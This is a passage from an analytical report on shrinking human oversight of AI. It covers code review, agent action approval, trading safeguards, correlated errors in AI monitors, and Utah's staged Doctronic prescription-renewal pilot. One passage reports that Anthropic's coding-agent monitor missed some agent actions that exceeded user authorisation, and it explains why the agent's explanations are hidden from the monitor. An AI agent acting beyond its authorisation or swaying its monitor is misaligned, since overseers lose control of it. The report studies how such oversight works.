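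The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no human had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

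The merge rate (the share of pull requests that the company adopted) stayed flat, and the revert rate (the share that undid earlier changes) fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the unread code had been full of obvious faults, developers would have had to undo much more of it.

Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate shows that the lost reviews were unnecessary. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it would stay high if they approved everything. Developers revert only faults that somebody has noticed, and He and colleagues point out that the revert rate does not capture defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use seen in April 2026, each developer had about 1.4 times as many reverts as they would have had without AI, but 1.8 times as many pull requests,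 so the share reverted fell.

The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other companies may see smaller changes. Data from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests in open-source projects that combined human and AI work closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people.

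Both findings can be true if reviewers take AI's work seriously but there is too much of it. At the company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other work by the same developer in the same month, and were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a similar pattern. AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", where the signs of automation were strongest, fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests got a human review. Their rate was only about 50 per cent before coding agents arrived, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

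### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many small steps, such as editing a file or running a command, and may ask permission before some of them. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of these requests. This figure, like any acceptance rate, doesn't show whether users read the requests.

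Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which may be a sensible use of their attention. The figures don't measure whether they interrupted in time, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before becoming experienced. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can supervise its product.

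People have much less opportunity to intervene late when an agent sends a prescription to a pharmacy than when it deletes a file, which a programmer can usually restore from a backup.

### How trading works without approval

Securities firms can't have a person approve every order, because their software may send thousands in a second. Regulators require other controls instead:

- Limits set in advance. Under a 2010 rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brokers must have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake.
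- Automatic halts. American exchanges normally stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day.
- A kill switch. Firms that use trading algorithms in the EU must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.
- Named responsible staff. An American broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply with the rule. EU firms must have staff who monitor trading in real time.

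A 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows why firms need controls that work without human approval. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August, an old function on that server became active again and began sending orders without tracking whether customers' requests had already been filled. While processing 212 small orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million.

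Knight Capital had staff who could have intervened. Before the market opened, its systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the faulty trading began, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. A limit that stopped trading when the firm's positions grew too large would not have required anyone to diagnose the fault, but the firm didn't have one that covered these trades.

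Medicine lacks two features that make such controls effective. A trading firm can measure its losses in dollars within seconds, so a computer can compare them with a limit. The harm from a wrong chemotherapy regimen may take months to appear, and then doctors have to separate it from the harm the cancer would have done anyway. A firm can also close a mistaken position, perhaps at a large loss, but a doctor cannot take back an overdose. Halts are also harder in medicine, because an exchange can close for 15 minutes, but an emergency department that stops using its software still has to treat patients.

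Some of the controls still transfer. The pharmacy's computer could block any dose above the maximum for the patient's latest kidney result, no matter who signed the order. It could also suspend the tool if the average dose jumped overnight. These rules would catch gross errors quickly, but they would miss a regimen that stays within the limits and is still the wrong choice for the patient.

Insurance looks closer to trading, since an insurer can measure claims in money and pay a wrongly denied one later. But a halt triggered by the insurer's losses would never go off, because a wrong denial, unlike Knight Capital's errors, saves the company money unless the patient appeals. The halt would have to depend on another measure, such as the share of a random sample of denials that an outside doctor would overturn.

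### One error in many patients

The kidney-test error could affect many patients. In their June 2026 viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing health care inequities on an unprecedented scale, while oversight depends on single reviewers whom institutions treat as neutral. Such reviewers can easily miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

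Suppose a tool gives the wrong dose to one patient in 200, always for the same reason, and 40 oncologists each sign 100 of its orders a year. The tool makes 20 errors a year, but each oncologist sees one only about every two years. If she catches it, she corrects the dose and has no reason to suspect the others. Without the tool, the oncologists would also make mistakes, perhaps more of them, but they wouldn't all make the same mistake in the same kind of patient.

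One advantage of a shared error is that developers can correct it everywhere at once. Knight makes this point about insurers, who could fix one rule instead of thousands of claims. But somebody has to bring the cases together first. The hospital could collect every override and the reason for it, then look for repeats. This would miss errors that no oncologist noticed, so the hospital would also need to compare outcomes between groups of patients.

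Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input to clinicians' deliberations, communities to govern the tools and have the power to suspend harmful ones, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The power to suspend is the closest of these to a kill switch, and it suits this problem well because it stops an error for everyone. But a community body would need the pooled data to know when to suspend a tool. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that where clinicians have enormous patient loads, as in many poorer countries, a system that depends on a person always being available is unrealistic and may increase the risk.

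### Software that chooses what people see

If people can't read everything, software could choose the cases that most need human review. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes predicting where a medical AI system will fail. The hospital would reject the system's output where failure is likely, accept it where success is clear, and send only the borderline cases to people. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest automatic checks that flag missing data, inconsistencies and unreliable recommendations for a clinician to review. They also suggest monitoring how often clinicians override the system. Neither paper reports a trial of its proposal.

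The attraction is clear from the capacity sum. If software picks 1,000 of the 10,000 daily recommendations, ten reviewers have nearly five minutes for each. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 are wrong, and that reviewers catch half of the errors they see in five minutes but only a tenth in 29 seconds. These rates are invented, but they show what the result depends on:

| What the ten reviewers read | Errors among those cases | Errors they catch |
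|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000 cases from a monitor that flags 80% of errors | 160 | 80 |
| 1,000 cases chosen at random | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 cases from a monitor that flags 5% of errors | 10 | 5 |

A good monitor quadruples the number of errors that the same ten people catch. With a bad one, they catch fewer than if they chose cases at random or rushed through everything. On these assumptions, the monitor has to flag more than 20 per cent of the errors for selective review to catch more than rushing does.

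The main objection is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the adviser system. If both read a patient summary that contains last year's kidney result, the monitor will find the dose correct and the case will never reach the oncologist. Using a monitor from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

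Anthropic's automatic monitor for its coding agent decides which actions to block so that users don't have to approve each one. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that they can't lead it to approve a bad action. In the company's tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users had authorised. It may still do better than a tired person who approves nearly everything. But the agent and the monitor come from the same company, and 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

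Institutions can make shared errors less likely by giving the monitor different information or a different method. A simple rule that flags any dose based on a kidney test more than a month old would catch the oncologist's case, however similar the two AI systems were. The rule would catch nothing else, so the hospital would need many such rules and someone to keep them up to date. The hospital would also have to give reviewers a random sample of the cases the monitor cleared.

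## Can human review be withdrawn in stages?

An institution that can't keep reviewing every case can start by reviewing them all, then decide which to leave unreviewed as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the last phase, physicians check only a small sample of renewals afterwards.

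### What Utah allowed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them agrees. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although the document is titled a draft and dated 2026, the Office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

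The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The Office explains in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

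A renewal works like this:

1. The patient gets a notice that names Doctronic, tells him he is dealing with AI, and explains how the company will use his data and how to complain to the state. He must acknowledge it before going on, and must consent to take part.
2. He proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match.
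3. The software looks up his pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. It asks about his condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
5. It approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and send it to a Doctronic physician, so a case can reach a physician even if the software doesn't flag it. But a dose that has become wrong since last year still looks normal on a prescription, so a pharmacist could miss it.

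Doctronic must report to the Office every month how many renewals the software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the software agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. Injured patients keep their right to sue. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Every renewal carries a physician's name, even if no physician has seen it. The Division promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they don't deal directly with the patient or other providers. That is fair to a physician who never saw the case. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that a licensed clinician is still responsible for their care and that licensing standards "are untouched". Although the standards haven't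 changed, the Division has agreed not to enforce some of them.

### Three phases, and which version is in force

The contract sets out three phases:

- In phase 1, physicians review every renewal decision before it takes effect, for the first 250 patients.
- In phase 2, they review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase 3, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

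Press accounts differ on how human review would be reduced in Utah's AI prescription pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the software would act alone. HLTH (2026) reported a review of 250 refills, then of a 10 per cent sample, followed by random audits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also put the 10 per cent sample in the second phase, but under the contract, physicians would review every case in that phase.

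The state has since changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves. The FAQ includes no change to the later phases, so the contract's figures of 1,000 patients and a 5 to 10 per cent sample presumably still apply.

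The new rule is stricter because a drug group can no longer advance on cases from other groups. But it counts prescriptions, while the contract counted patients. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back for a second or third drug. If everyone renewed three drugs in the same group, 250 prescriptions would cover only about 83 people.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but neither version specifies how good the results must be.

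### The first five months

The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after its launch. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the first five months as percentages. Out of every 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What the software did | What the first physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | Renewal was appropriate | 65 or 66 |
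| | More information was needed | 6 or 7 |
| Escalated the case (28) | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| | Escalation was overcautious | 9 |

The 6 or 7 requests in the second row matter most for the later phases. In phase 2, these renewals would reach the pharmacy before anyone asked for the missing information, such as a laboratory result.

A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software, and mostly thought the first had been too careful. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it, agreement rises from 91 to 97 per cent, which leaves about two requests in 100 that neither accepted. But this way of counting can only raise the figure, because the second physician didn't review the 65 or so renewals that the first accepted, and might have rejected some of them.

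The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, judging their employer's product. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company charges patients $4 per renewal. A physician who spent five minutes on each would bring in $48 an hour, which would hardly pay for her time. The company therefore has a strong reason to want quick reviews and an early end to phase 1.

Independent physicians could have missed some errors too, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys takes metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memo that kidney tests matter for metformin and that pharmacy records don't reliably include them. If the records lack the tests and the patient doesn't mention his kidneys, the software approves the renewal, the physician agrees, and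 the case counts as a success. The physician couldn't have caught this error by reading the record more carefully, as the oncologist who overlooked last week's test could have.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, but a patient whose drug slowly damages his kidneys may not connect the harm with a renewal. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor or, at most, moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office thinks ordinary users are unlikely to come to harm.

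### How much can 250 cases show?

Suppose phase 1 had produced no harmful renewals in 250 independent cases, and the reviewers would have recognised one. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. After another 1,000 clean cases in phase 2, that upper limit would fall to 0.24 per cent. If the system then handled 10,000 renewals a year, up to 24 of them could be harmful.

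These limits apply to the average case, but the drugs on the list differ greatly in risk. The contract puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If the state uses these classes as its medication groups, only ten of the 250 prescriptions in this group might be for apixaban. Finding no errors in those ten would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 26 per cent for that drug.

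Retrospective review is safer for renewals than it would be for chemotherapy, because a physician who finds a bad renewal the next day can phone the patient after he has taken only one or two of his 90 pills. In phase 3, patients outside the monthly sample lose this protection, and the sample is too small to find rare errors reliably.

### The call for suspension

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires someone to check again that the drug still works, that the dose is still right and that nothing else the patient takes interferes with it. Patients who keep refilling without these checks can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

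The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. The reply is a good answer to whether patients were in danger in April, but it gives little indication of what will happen once physicians stop approving renewals. The department invited the Board to examine the data and future proposals, and the two later formed a joint working group.

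The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on the later phases. It wrote to the Board that software that agrees with physicians isn't necessarily safe to use without them. Before physicians step back, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups worse than others.

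Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who proposed matching disclosure to risk, takes a middle position. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she recognises meaningful safeguards, including the staged review and the ban on using patients' data for other purposes, but finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when its errors injure patients.

Events have supported her. In May the Office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service and found a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. They would have taken away much of the patient's right to sue, which the contract had preserved. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office now tells patients in its FAQ that participating companies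 may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves against it.

Mello also warns of scope creep, in which a company makes significant changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations overcautious. His co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add more drugs. Both changes might help patients, but physicians' agreement with the cautious system doesn't show that a more lenient one is safe. The Office says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

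### What patients could gain

The case for the pilot rests on the harm to people who can't get a prescription renewed. Medical Economics (2026) describes a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and skips doses while waiting three weeks for an appointment, which raises the risk of a stroke. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to a survey cited in the Office's memo. The shortage may get worse. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, told KPCW that up to 40 per cent of today's providers will have retired by 2035 (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

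The Office also argues that ordinary renewals get less scrutiny than critics imagine. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills without reviewing each one closely, so comparing the software with a careful physician makes current practice look more careful than it is. That is a fair point, although the Office admits that national data on how carefully doctors review refills are limited. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic handles.

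Supporters often cite an estimate that links missed medication to 125,000 American deaths a year, but people miss doses for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and faster renewals address only some of them. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, often for 30 days, so a patient who runs out may not have to go without medication. The Office has said that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Until it has that evidence, nobody can say how much risk the extra access justifies.

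In response to the criticism, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. It chose not to require either because that would shut out some of the people with the worst access to care. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding, a physician visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

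### More pilots, and a contract at its end

The state has started an independent review of Doctronic's reported data, but the published figures still come from the company's physicians. The agreement's original 12 months ended in late October 2026. According to the FAQ as of 24 October, the Office had to decide on any continuation, and it remains unclear whether it has extended the agreement.

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's software assesses acne from photographs of the face and starts treatment, which Doctronic's software is not allowed to do. The state also signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University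 of Utah Health to test AI tools.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of Nolla's phases. Compared with Doctronic's, they look like this:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs | Prescribes eight acne medicines for the skin |
| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
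| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample after that | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Pass mark | None in the published contract | 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
| Who runs the reviews | Doctronic's physicians | A physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board oversees them |

A hard stop is a case that the software must pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Nolla's rule improves on Doctronic's because it treats missed hard stops, which are dangerous, separately and doesn't leave the company to run its own reviews.

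Whether Doctronic meets the 95 per cent mark depends on how the state counts. It would fail with the first physician's 91 per cent and pass with the 97 per cent that includes the second, so the state has to specify the method in advance. Testing the rule against missed hard stops also requires enough patients who should be stopped. If 20 of the first 100 patients should be stopped and the software stops all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

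### When should review shrink?

A defensible rule would have to deal with each of these weaknesses:

1. The state sets a limit on harmful renewals in advance, and review shrinks only when the upper bound on their rate falls below it. A limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. Independent physicians could check a sample of ordinary refills first, so that the state doesn't demand far more of the software than of doctors.
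2. Drugs advance according to their risk. Vitamin D could advance early, while blood thinners might stay under prior review indefinitely.
3. Independent physicians judge a random share of the cases without seeing the software's recommendation, and with the patient's full record and recent tests.
4. Fictitious patients with hidden reasons for refusal test whether the software escalates when it should.
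5. Somebody contacts patients later and checks for hospital admissions, because agreement between reviewers can't reveal harm that they all missed.
6. Review can increase again. A major update or a more lenient setting restarts the count, and a set number of harmful renewals brings back prior review automatically. Utah can cancel the pilot at any time, but the contract names no result that would move it back a phase.
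7. The state decides, not the company, and publishes its reasons.

Three thousand reviews at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and the contract lists nine classes of drugs. For low-risk drugs, the state could reasonably accept a higher limit and far fewer cases, since a mistake with a vitamin rarely matters.

The American Medical Association (AMA) might reject even a strict version of this rule. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes a clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight. If that means a physician must check each case, no evidence could justify phase 3. But HealthDay reports a slightly different argument from Whyte. He says AI that practises by itself must meet standards as high as those for humans, and he doubts it can. Evidence could answer that objection. The AMA also represents the profession whose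 work the software would take over. That doesn't make its concerns wrong, but it is a reason to also ask for evidence that physicians' checks catch errors.

Others want to license AI systems roughly as states license doctors. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for such a framework. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that State of Utah officials prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, outlines one version. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would then enforce professional standards as it does for physicians. Utah is also considering other models, such as requiring AI to work under a physician's supervision.

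The residency resembles Utah's phases, since a junior doctor also earns independence gradually under supervision. But software, unlike a doctor, can change overnight with one update. A licence for an AI system would therefore have to name the version and the drugs it covers and lapse when either changes, which would make it much more like Utah's contract than a doctor's licence.
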